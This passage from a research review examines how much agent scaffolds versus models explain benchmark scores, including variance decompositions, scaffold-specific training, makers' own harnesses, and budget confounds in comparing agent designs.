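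Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the scaffold controls what information the model receives about its own run, including whether it receives reports of errors. They therefore treat recovery from errors as a property of the scaffold that a better model cannot improve.

Both the model and the scaffold matter when a run goes wrong. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 signs of failure in runs by five models, and in 180 cases the model responded without a prompt from the scaffold. The scaffold still mattered because some failures never reached the model. For example, PI, a minimal scaffold in that study, sets no default time limit on shell commands, so when a command hangs, the model has nothing to respond to.

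### Splitting the variation

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination of three models and three scaffolds twice. The minimal scaffold keeps the full history in context and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold compresses the history, offers fewer tools and retries failures. The full scaffold adds a check after every step and can return to an earlier state when it detects a loop or contradiction. The table gives success rates in per cent.

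| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

They measure the scaffold's effect on one model by the variance of its three scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean. For GLM-5.1 this is

```
((52.5 − 58.17)² + (56.5 − 58.17)² + (65.5 − 58.17)²) / 3 = 29.56
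```

The variance between scaffolds is 12.17 for GPT-5.4 and 13.72 for Kimi K2.6, and the mean across all models is 18.48. The variance between models is 1.72, 1.17 and 4.22 for the three scaffolds, with a mean of 2.37. The mean variance between scaffolds is therefore 7.8 times the mean variance between models.

Both means also contain the interaction between model and scaffold. GLM-5.1 averages 0.1 points above the overall mean and the full scaffold averages 5.1 above it, so together they predict a score of 63.2. The actual score is 65.5, and the extra 2.3 points are the interaction. Splitting the total variance as in *MedicalHarness* gives three parts:

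| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 16.67 | 88% |
| Interaction | 1.81 | 9% |
| Model | 0.56 | 3% |

Adding the scaffold-model interaction to the scaffold variance gives a ratio of 18.48, while adding it to the model variance gives 2.37. Most of the "model variance" in the published ratio is therefore interaction, and the three models hardly differ on average.

### Why the ratio is so high

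Zhang and colleagues picked these models because they had nearly the same scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). This suits a claim about comparable models, but it also makes a small model variance likely. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in every scaffold, the mean scaffold variance would still be 18.48, but the mean model variance would be about 104.

The scaffolds, however, were built to differ, and without the minimal one the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. In the minimal scaffold, agents often found a plausible fix and then ran out of steps. Even the full scaffold had tight limits of 50 steps per task and 4,096 output tokens per reply. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open model, in mini-SWE-agent on almost all of SWE-bench Verified, and it solved about two-thirds of the tasks. GPT-5.4 never averaged more than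 63.5% in Zhang and colleagues' grid. The task samples differ, but this suggests that all three scaffolds held the models back.

#### How many reversals chance would produce

Zhang and colleagues also compared each pair of models in each pair of scaffolds, and the order of the models reversed in six of the nine comparisons. For example, GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 in the minimal scaffold but lost to it in the full one.

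Six disagreements is the maximum possible, because two models can finish in only two orders, so at least two of the three scaffolds must produce the same order for any pair. If the models were equally good and chance decided their order, we would expect 4.5 disagreements. Six is therefore weak evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds.

Three of the six results depend on leads of half a percentage point, or one attempt in 200. Both of these leads were ties in the first of the two runs. The binomial standard error of each score is about 3.5 points, but comparisons are less noisy than this suggests because every combination of model and scaffold attempted the same tasks.

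It is unclear from the repeated runs how much noise remains. The two runs in each cell differ by at most one point, which is surprisingly close. Liu and Han found that a rerun usually changed the outcome of 6% to 13% of tasks, which would typically move a score on 100 tasks by two or three points. The full scaffold scores 8.5 to 13 points higher than the minimal one across all three models, and a gain this large and consistent is much less likely to be due to chance.

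### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds that developers use: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. They counted how many outcomes changed when they ran the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified a second time.

| What changed between the runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
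| The model | 26% |

Changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as running the same agent again. Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a real difference, since a test of that size would detect a 13-point gap only about half the time. Liu and Han therefore also ran four of the models on the remaining 447 tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over reruns. The scores for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks it completed in all three scaffolds.

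| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.9 | 69.7 | 66.6 |

Within any one scaffold, Opus scored 22 to 27 points higher than Qwen3.6-35B. The largest difference between scaffolds was about nine points.

Mini-SWE-agent does well here even though it gives the model only a shell and never shortens the history. Its instructions and tool descriptions take 800 tokens, compared with 16,600 in Claude Code. With Opus, it came within two points of Claude Code and solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks, while Claude Code solved 36 or 37. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models and found that mini-SWE-agent beat the more elaborate OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, by 59.8% to 52.6% with Qwen3.5-35B and by 45.4%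 to 42.0% with GLM-4.7-Flash.

SWE-bench Verified may understate the value of a scaffold, because some models were trained on its solutions and can reproduce them with less help. Liu and Han got similar results on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, but they tested only one model.

The choice of scaffold had a large effect in two cases, but in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by eight to nine points, probably because it did not let the model continue when a reply hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

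The scaffold had a clearer effect on cost. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. For Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the scaffolds' costs were within 10% of each other.

### The same formula on other data

Other studies also tend to find larger differences between models than between scaffolds. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the scores of twelve models in one scaffold span 16.8 points. Five scaffolds with GPT-5.5 span 4.9 points, and three with Claude Opus 4.7 span 7.2. These ranges somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a range tends to grow with the number of things compared. In *OfficePrism* (2026), which covers business tasks, the median gap across five scaffolds is 8.6 points.

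*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as repairing data or preparing reports. Eight of the models averaged between 66 and 71 out of 100, so they are a good test of the claim about comparable models.

The next table lists the ratios that Zhang and colleagues' formula gives for the published scores. A ratio above 1 means that scores varied more between scaffolds than between models.

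| Comparison | Mean scaffold variance | Mean model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full grid | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| The same grid without the minimal scaffold | 9.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, the eight similar models | 4.3 | 4.5 | about 1 |
| Li and colleagues, five models on hard terminal tasks | 39 | 328 | 0.12 |
| Liu and Han, the four models above | 5.4 | 88 | 0.06 |

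The ratio of scaffold variance to model variance differs more than a hundredfold across studies, mainly because they chose different models. With similar models and existing scaffolds, as in *Harness-Bench*, the two variances are about equal. This is consistent with the cautious claim that scaffold variance is often "comparable to or larger than" model variance, but not with a general ratio near 8. Zhang and colleagues do not present their ratio of 7.8 as universal.

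A single bad pairing of model and scaffold can also dominate such a figure. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two models left out of the *Harness-Bench* row, has a scaffold variance of 214 because it scored only 25.9 in Goose and 34.3 in Nanobot, compared with its best score of 65.1 in OpenCode.

### When the better model depends on the scaffold

Li and colleagues give a more convincing example of models that suit different scaffolds. They tested 22 pairings of models and scaffolds on each of three benchmarks. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems, the success rates of two frontier models were:

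| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |

Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands, and each score counts one run per task, so the lead could be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for its 19-task deficit in PI. The evidence is therefore strong that the difference between the models depends on the scaffold, but weaker that Claude is really the better model in OpenHands.

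The runs suggest some reasons. GPT-6 Astra set time limits on most of its shell commands in PI, which protected it from commands that never returned. Kimi K3 often left out a required part of an edit command. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action, which ended 48 of Kimi's runs. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points, while each of the other four models did best in another scaffold on at least one benchmark.

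Such reversals also appear outside coding. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when a reviewer checked its work (93.6% correct) and last when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). However, the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and the overall test for an interaction between model and scaffold is not quite significant (p = 0.07). *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold reverses the order of models within a benchmark.

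#### Just a wrapper?

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, analyses the scores and costs of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On scientific programming tasks, a specialised scaffold made the models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order on GAIA when the scaffold changed, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

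It is less clear how often this happens. In their main text, Gundlach and colleagues describe substantial reordering on most benchmarks, but in the appendix they write that most pairs of scaffolds preserve the ranking moderately well.

They also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, once they control for price and benchmark. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold matched another's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. This is good evidence that scaffolds affect value for money. It is weaker evidence on whether the scaffold or the model matters more for accuracy, because stronger models usually cost more, and controlling for price removes part of their advantage.

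The structure of the data probably also makes scaffolds look more important relative to models. Most scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so the regression can fit each scaffold's effect to that benchmark, but it gives each model a single effect across all the benchmarks it was tested on.

#### A model without reversals

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, take the opposite approach and assume that there is no interaction. They borrow a method for scoring exams, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. For agents, they divide ability into two parts:

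```
P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)
```

The function σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. In this formula, a scaffold adds the same amount to every model's ability, so any two models keep the same order in every scaffold. The formula therefore cannot represent the reversals that Li and colleagues report.

The formula can still be useful for forecasting. Ge and colleagues used it to predict how new pairings of model and scaffold would perform on coding benchmarks, when each had already appeared separately in the data. The predictions beat a baseline that used only each task's average success rate. This suggests that general ability and task difficulty explain much of an agent's success, even if the formula will sometimes rank two close models in the wrong order.

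### Do scaffold gaps shrink as models improve?

The evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* gives the best support for the idea that scaffolds matter less as models improve. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Qwen3.8-27B was an outlier, with a gap of 39 points between its best and worst scores, compared with 5.0 to 9.5 points for the other nine models. Without Qwen, the correlation was −0.67.

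Qwen's failures in Goose show how a more capable model could narrow the gap between scaffolds. Qwen kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose does not have, while other models used the shell to read the same files.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in *Harness-Bench*. Its scores, which give credit for partial success, were fairly stable across scaffolds, but the share of tasks on which it met every requirement ranged from 23.0% to 32.1%. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, so some of this range is noise.

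The gap between scaffolds shows a similar decline among small local models. In their Mingbird study, Wang and Huang found a gap of 0.80 out of 1 with a model of about 2 billion parameters, 0.41 at 4 billion, 0.37 at 12 billion and 0.26 at 35 billion. The last figure excludes a scaffold that failed to connect properly. The models came from different families, however, so size may not be the cause.

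In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested five scaffolds with four models between 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters. They concluded that the direction of the trend across model sizes depended on which scaffolds and models they included. They also summarise a ten-model comparison of mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, in which more capable models benefited less from a change of scaffold on bug fixing but more on open-ended software work.

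Frontier models can still have large gaps between scaffolds. On the harder GAIA questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had a larger gap than the weaker Claude models. In Li and colleagues' results for Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5's scores varied by 27 points across the four scaffolds in the table above.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how hard the tasks are for each model. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored between 3% and 10% in those four scaffolds. The gap was only six points because the model failed nearly every task, and a somewhat better model would have more room to benefit from a good scaffold. A model that solves almost every task also has little to gain from a better scaffold.

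Ge and colleagues' formula gives the size of the second effect. A scaffold that raises one model's chance of success from 50% to 60% would raise another's from 90% to only about 93%, even though it adds the same amount to both models' ability. The two-point gap for Claude Opus 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified, where it scores above 93%, is therefore weak evidence that strong models no longer need a good scaffold. A fairer test would compare several generations of models on tasks that each generation solves about half the time. Gundlach and colleagues could not test for a trend because their data cover too little time.

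## Does training a model in one scaffold change which scaffold wins?

Training a model in one scaffold probably does change which scaffold wins, although few studies test this directly. Training can make a model much better in one scaffold, but most training studies do not test the competing scaffolds with models trained for them.

The problem affects every comparison that runs the same model in several scaffolds. Suppose a company trains its model on thousands of runs in its own coding agent, where the model edits files by writing patches. The model may make more mistakes in a scaffold where it has to replace one piece of text with another, even if that method is easier to learn. Its scores then reflect its familiarity with each scaffold as well as each scaffold's quality.

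To separate these effects, a researcher can train one copy of a model in scaffold A and another in scaffold B, then test both copies in both scaffolds. If S(A, B) is the score of the copy trained in A and tested in B, the average benefit of familiarity is

```
([S(A, A) − S(B, A)] + [S(B, B) − S(A, B)]) / 2
```

Each pair of square brackets compares the two copies in the same scaffold, so the scaffold's quality cancels out. The difference S(A, A) − S(B, B) compares the scaffolds when each has a model trained for it. *Agents Learn Their Runtime* used this crossed design with persistent and stateless interpreters, but most training studies report only one or two of the four scores.

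### Training on example runs

In 2024, Wang, Chen and colleagues released CodeActInstruct, a set of 7,139 example runs in which GPT and Claude models acted by writing code. They favoured runs in which the model corrected its own errors. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on a mixture of these runs and about 69,000 general conversations. The table compares their fine-tuned Mistral with the standard chat version.

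| Test | Action format | Standard Mistral | After CodeActInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINT, unfamiliar tasks | Code | 9.7 | 32.4 |
| M3ToolEval | Code | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| MiniWoB++ (computer tasks) | Text | 0.5 | 46.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Text | 4.0 | 15.9 |

The largest gain came on a test with text actions, although the example runs contain only code actions. Much of what the model learned was therefore not specific to code. It may have learned to work over several turns, for instance, or to follow formatting instructions. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test the trained model in both formats on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether training increased the advantage of code over text. The later *HyperTool* experiment is better evidence because it trained a separate copy of a model for each format, and the copy that wrote code still did better.

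Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, for their recursive scaffold by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on runs from the much larger Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder attempted 750 long-input tasks three times each in that scaffold. They kept about 1,000 runs that scored above zero and lasted more than one turn, and trained on the root model's part of each run. They left out the sub-calls because these are mostly ordinary questions that a general model can already answer.

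In the recursive scaffold, the trained model beat the original Qwen3-8B by a median of 28% in relative terms across four benchmarks and finished more than three times as fast. The training tasks came from a different benchmark, so the model learned something about using the scaffold, not just about the test tasks.

Part of what the trained model learned was how to submit an answer. The scaffold has one command for answering in text and another for returning a variable, and Qwen3-Coder often confused them, misusing the first in 16% of turns and the second in 13%. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab corrected these mistakes before training and found that the resulting model did much better. A scaffold with a simpler way to submit answers might not need this part of the training. The researchers did not train a copy for ReAct or CodeAct, so the 28% gain measures how much training helps in the recursive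 scaffold, not how that scaffold compares with others.

### Rewarding parents and children

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. Delegation complicates this, because a correct final answer doesn't show which sub-agents did their work well. Recursive Agent Optimization, the method of Gandhi and colleagues, gives each agent in the execution tree its own reward:

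```
R(X) = s(X) + λ × (average of s over X's children)
```

Here s(X), between 0 and 1, measures how well the agent did its own task X. An agent without children gets only s(X). The number λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating tasks that the children complete.

Suppose a parent counts the late deliveries in the 40 customer letters by giving one letter to each child. If λ is 0.4, the total is right and 38 children judge their letters correctly, the parent gets a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 38/40 = 1.38. The other two children get 0, even if their errors cancelled out in the total.

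The bonus depends on the sub-agents' success rate because, when it rewarded the number of successes, the model learned to launch many unnecessary sub-agents for easy tasks, and its own success rate eventually collapsed.

The same model is used for every agent in the tree, so training has to balance one root agent against possibly dozens of sub-agents. Gandhi and colleagues give each depth the same total weight. They also reduce every reward by the average root reward in other attempts at the same original task. On crafting tasks, the model reached 89% with separate rewards for sub-agents and equal weight for each depth, and 61% with neither.

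#### Against a trained single agent

Gandhi and colleagues also trained a single agent on each set of tasks, which makes their comparison fairer than most. TextCraft-Synth is a crafting game with invented items and recipes. OOLONG-Real has questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and DeepDive has questions that need several linked web searches.

| Test | Single agent | Recursive agent |
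|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth, 8,000-token context | 24% | 95% |
| TextCraft-Synth, long context | 73% | 96% |
| The same, hard tasks only | 20% | 88% |
| OOLONG-Real, average score out of 1 | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | 24% | 40% |

The long-context crafting result is the strongest. Both agents had enough context for every task and trained only on medium-difficulty tasks, yet the recursive agent did far better on the hard ones. The DeepDive result is less certain because it rests on a difference of eight questions in a 50-question test.

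The OOLONG-Real comparison was less even. The training service limited the context to 32,000 tokens, but the shortest transcripts had about 55,000. The single agent could never read a whole transcript during training, so it learned to rely on keyword searches. At test time its 256,000-token window was large enough for the transcripts, but the agent still mostly searched, probably out of a habit formed under the training limit. In the runs where both agents scored above zero, it used an average of only 21,000 tokens on transcripts of about 175,000.

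Recursion's effect on token use and running time also varied widely across the tasks. On crafting tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent used about a fifth as many tokens as the other agent. On DeepDive it used 28 times as many and took 18 times as long, because each search usually depended on the one before and the sub-agents could rarely work in parallel. On an easier test, finding a single relevant email, recursion sped up early learning, but the two agents ended up about equal.

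#### Putting the single agent in another scaffold

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether extra attempts could make up for the lack of delegation. They gave the trained single agent up to 25 attempts per task and counted its best one. This favors the single agent, because it assumes that the agent can undo its crafting and that a perfect judge picks the best answer. On hard crafting tasks, the single agent reached only 48%, compared with 88% for the recursive agent, which used about half as many steps. On OOLONG-Real, the best of 25 attempts scored 0.291, below the recursive agent's 0.320.

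Gandhi and colleagues also put the model trained as a single agent in a chain-of-agents scaffold on OOLONG-Real. Each agent reads part of the transcript and passes a summary to the next, until a final agent answers. This scored 0.203, barely above the 0.187 for one ordinary attempt. They conclude that models should train in the scaffold they will use. That is plausible, but the chain differs in design from their recursive scaffold and used far fewer steps. A more direct test would run the model trained as a single agent in the recursive scaffold, and the recursively trained model in a single loop.

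### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, separately in four set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model read the whole input in its prompt. In Pi, it had the input in a file and could use shell commands or start sub-agents through structured tool calls. In CodeAct, it had the input in a Python variable but couldn't make sub-calls. The recursive scaffold also stored the input in a variable, but let the model's programs make sub-calls.

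Each copy trained with reinforcement learning on short tasks, then faced longer versions of them. The table shows five of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Training input (tokens) | Test input (tokens) | Can a program solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | Yes |
| GraphWalks | up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | Yes |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | No |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | No |
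| Ada-LEval | 8,000 | 128,000 | No |

The plain model often did better than the others on the short training tasks, but much of its improvement did not carry over to the long ones. In the recursive scaffold, the model learned more slowly, but its scores on long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on short ones.

#### Locally in-distribution

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab explain this with a property they call "locally in-distribution". A task has this property when every call gives the model a familiar kind of input that it can handle, even if the task as a whole is new.

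Suppose a model is trained on sets of 40 customer letters and then given 4,000. In a ReAct loop that reads one letter per turn, the final prompt grows from 42,000 tokens to about 4 million, far longer than any prompt in training. In a recursive scaffold, each sub-call still gets one letter. The root model writes the same short Python loop as before, which now runs over more letters, and its context hardly grows if it prints only the total.

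This also explains why CodeAct was enough for some benchmarks. In GraphWalks, the model has to follow links in a graph, and a program that does this for a small graph also works for a large one. Once the model has learned to write that program, it has little more to learn about handling longer inputs. CodeAct struggled without sub-calls on OOLONG, where the model has to read each item to judge it.

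Pi also had sub-agents, but on tasks like OOLONG it learned methods that did not scale, such as having sub-agents read fixed parts of the input or writing out long intermediate lists itself. Having sub-agents was therefore not enough without a program to call them repeatedly.

The recursive scaffold also did best when the subject changed but the method stayed the same. In one test, the model was trained to classify trivia questions and then had to identify spam. To check the explanation, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab compared the accuracy of OOLONG sub-calls and found it was about the same on the test tasks as on the training tasks.

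Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) independently support the idea in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They trained small models on the same solved problems, but one model was given all the earlier working at every step and the other only the current subproblem. With enough data, both did well on problems like those in training. On somewhat longer problems, the model given all the earlier working failed, while the other stayed accurate.

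This was partly because the full working contained misleading shortcuts. If an intermediate result always happens to equal the final answer in training, a model that can see that result may learn to copy it, which a model shown only the current subproblem can't do. However, these problems came already divided into the correct subproblems, and an agent has to find a correct division itself.

#### RLM-27B

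On eight harder benchmarks with long inputs, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab first tested two models without extra training. The average scores were:

| Model | Plain | Pi | CodeAct | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 22.6 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 34.9 | 36.5 | 46.1 |

The scaffolds rank in exactly the opposite order for the two models, with the recursive scaffold last for the older model and first for the newer one. Reinforcement learning on the short tasks raised the older model's recursive score from last place to 22.3, almost level with the plain set-up. This shows that training can change the order, but the other set-ups did not get the same training in this test. The newer model gained only 2.4 points, probably because the short tasks called for different methods from the harder benchmarks.

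For RLM-27B, they instead designed practice tasks around the methods that the benchmarks require. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 separate examples from each benchmark and had it find a program that could solve them, then invent tasks with different content that the same program would solve. In some of these tasks, fake sub-calls returned prepared answers, which made training cheaper. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 example runs, mostly from the root model.

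This raised the average score in the recursive scaffold from 46.1 to 58.5, a relative gain of 26.9%. Total token use fell from about 721,000 per run to 385,000. The model made sub-calls in 97% of runs, up from 43%, and reached the 40-turn limit in 1% of runs, down from 33%. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing more runs within the limit.

About 70% of the gain came from three of the eight benchmarks, and the BrowseComp-Plus score hardly changed (64.8 to 64.9). Because the practice tasks targeted these benchmarks, the result measures how well a model can learn methods suited to known kinds of tasks. It doesn't show that RLM-27B would do as well on unfamiliar ones. A copy trained on similar examples in CodeAct or Pi might also have improved.

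Another experiment shows more directly that a scaffold feature can hurt performance until the model has learned to use it. RLM-27B had to solve four tasks in a row, each unlocking the next, and solved all four in 55% of cases. When the prompt suggested handing the remaining tasks to a fresh recursive call, its success rate fell to 47%. After the model was trained on examples of this method, the rate rose to 78%.

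#### How even was the comparison?

Zhang and Khattab helped invent the recursive scaffold, so they have an interest in its success. They also made several choices that could have favoured it. They told the CodeAct agent that it could print the entire input, but cut off the recursive scaffold's printed output at about 20,000 characters. This encouraged the CodeAct agent to fill its context, and means that sub-calls were not the only difference between the two scaffolds. They also gave the recursive scaffold detailed advice on dividing tasks. When they removed it, the results were similar except on MRCRv2, where the model learned a method that did not work on long inputs.

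The researchers gave Pi an advantage by training its sub-agents as well as its root model, but they also limited each tool result to 6,000 bytes. They used only one random seed, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs. The broad pattern is still credible because it fits the separate work of Gandhi and colleagues and of Yang, Li and colleagues, but the exact ranking of Pi, CodeAct and the recursive scaffold is less certain.

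### Do models do best in their makers' scaffolds?

If AI companies train their models heavily in their own products, GPT models should do best in Codex and Claude models in Claude Code. The evidence on whether they do is inconsistent.

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared models in their developers' own scaffolds and in a neutral one on 80 coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's scaffold, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. Neither difference is statistically significant. In Anthropic's scaffold, Opus scored 9 points lower on tasks in code repositories but almost 24 points higher on programming contest problems, of which there were only 19.

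METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found no general advantage for the companies' scaffolds. In *PatentAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol did best in Claude Code, and Claude Opus did best in Hermes. In *DAR* (2026), a test of reasoning about rules, GPT-5.2 scored much higher in Terminus-KIRA, an independent scaffold, than in Codex.

Other studies found a clear advantage for models in their makers' scaffolds, but it may not come from training. In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), GPT-5 solved 70 computer security challenges in Codex, 57 in OpenCode and 58 in Pi. Codex cost about 2.3 times as much, because the other scaffolds stopped exploring earlier on many failed attempts. Models in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) did better on average in their makers' scaffolds than in the benchmark's own, but Claude Code used 1.5 to 3 times as many tokens and had no enforced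 spending limit.

*ClawsBench* (2026) suggests another cause. On simulated office tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 29 points higher in Codex than in OpenClaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. These gaps shrank to 6 points and 1 point when both scaffolds also had written guidance on the tools and tasks. Much of the original advantage therefore probably came from instructions that OpenClaw lacked, although good instructions can also help a model use an unfamiliar scaffold.

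Company scaffolds can also contain tools that suit only the company's own models. *kw-bench* (2026) ran another company's model in Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code turned PDFs into page images, which stayed in the context and made every later call longer. The model's connection could not use the format of Codex's editing and search tools. These problems would lower the model's scores even if training had no effect. Outside researchers also can't test a version of GPT-5 without the training OpenAI gave it, so they can't measure how much that training helps in Codex.

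### Moving a trained model to another scaffold

Researchers can train an open model in one scaffold and then test it in another. *Harness-S* (2026) found that its trained model kept its lead over models trained with other methods in Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scored lower there than in the scaffold used for training. The lead shows that some of the learning carried over. The model may have scored lower because those scaffolds were unfamiliar or because they suit the tasks less well.

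*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model while another model kept improving the scaffold's tools and automatic checks. Removing them after training lowered scores by up to 7.7 points. This result is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have come to depend on the tools and checks, but good tools could also help a model that had never trained with them.

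The choice of scaffold can change whether training appears to have worked. *CoTrace* (2026) tested an open model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software problems, before and after fine-tuning. In mini-SWE-agent, the model's score fell from 34.7% to 24.7% after fine-tuning, and in 155 cases the fine-tuned model finished without submitting a fix. In a scaffold developed alongside it, the fine-tuned model scored 35.0% and failed to submit a fix in only 64 cases. A test in mini-SWE-agent alone would suggest that fine-tuning had made the model much worse at fixing software, although much of the loss came from runs that submitted nothing. But the 35.0% does not show that fine-tuning helped, because the original model also improved in a scaffold adapted to it.

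## What else varies when scaffolds are compared, and how can a study control it?

Two scaffolds rarely differ only in their agent loop. One may also have a larger budget, better tools or a more carefully written prompt, and readers can mistake the effects of these differences for an effect of the loop. Budget is usually the most serious confounder, because a scaffold that makes more model calls has more chances to find the answer.

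### Bundled changes

In the SWE-bench Verified experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the improved scaffold beat the minimal one by about five points. The two differed in at least a dozen ways, including how they handled old steps and whether they accepted an empty fix, and any of these could account for the gain. Starace's GAIA study has a similar confound, because the ReAct agent had a web browser while the planning scaffolds had a search tool.

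Changing one component at a time, the usual control, can mislead when components depend on each other. In the recursive-model experiments, for example, sub-calls helped on OOLONG mainly when the input was in a variable. A researcher who tested sub-calls only with the input in the context would have concluded that they hardly matter.

Testing every combination of components avoids this problem. Three components that can each be on or off make 2³ = 8 scaffolds, which is manageable, but ten make 1,024, so researchers have to vary only the few components they are studying and hold the rest fixed.

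### Unequal budgets

Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which the same model twice received the same request to build a game. As a single agent, it produced a broken game in 20 minutes for $9. In a multi-agent scaffold, it produced a game that ran, in six hours and for $200. The single agent could have made 22 attempts for the same money, though the multi-agent scaffold may well be better.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers who looked only at accuracy were crediting elaborate designs with gains that came from expensive retrying, and that simple baselines often did better once cost was controlled. It proposes plotting accuracy against cost to find the agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent can match.

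#### Why repeated sampling is the right baseline

Suppose a simple agent answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent. If it answers each question five times and takes a majority vote, it is right whenever at least three answers are right:

```
10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68
```

A scaffold that makes five calls and scores 65% therefore beats a single attempt by the simple agent but loses to a plain vote.

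Real attempts at the same task are not fully independent, because a hard task is hard every time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt. If its attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed on 88% of tasks, but the actual figure was 52.9%. That is still 18.5 points above the single-attempt rate with no change to the scaffold, although an agent could get the full gain only if it could recognise which attempt was correct.

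*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) describes earlier experiments on debate, in which five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Across 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate was right 71.5% of the time, but a majority vote over the five initial answers was right 74.7% of the time.

The vote beat the debate with fewer tokens, so this comparison is sound despite the unequal token budgets. A win for the debate would have been hard to interpret, because its extra tokens could have explained the result. A study that aims to show that a complex scaffold helps must give the simple baseline at least as many tokens.

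Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked nine published studies against this standard. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a repeated-sampling baseline, but in 53 of these they did not beat that baseline.

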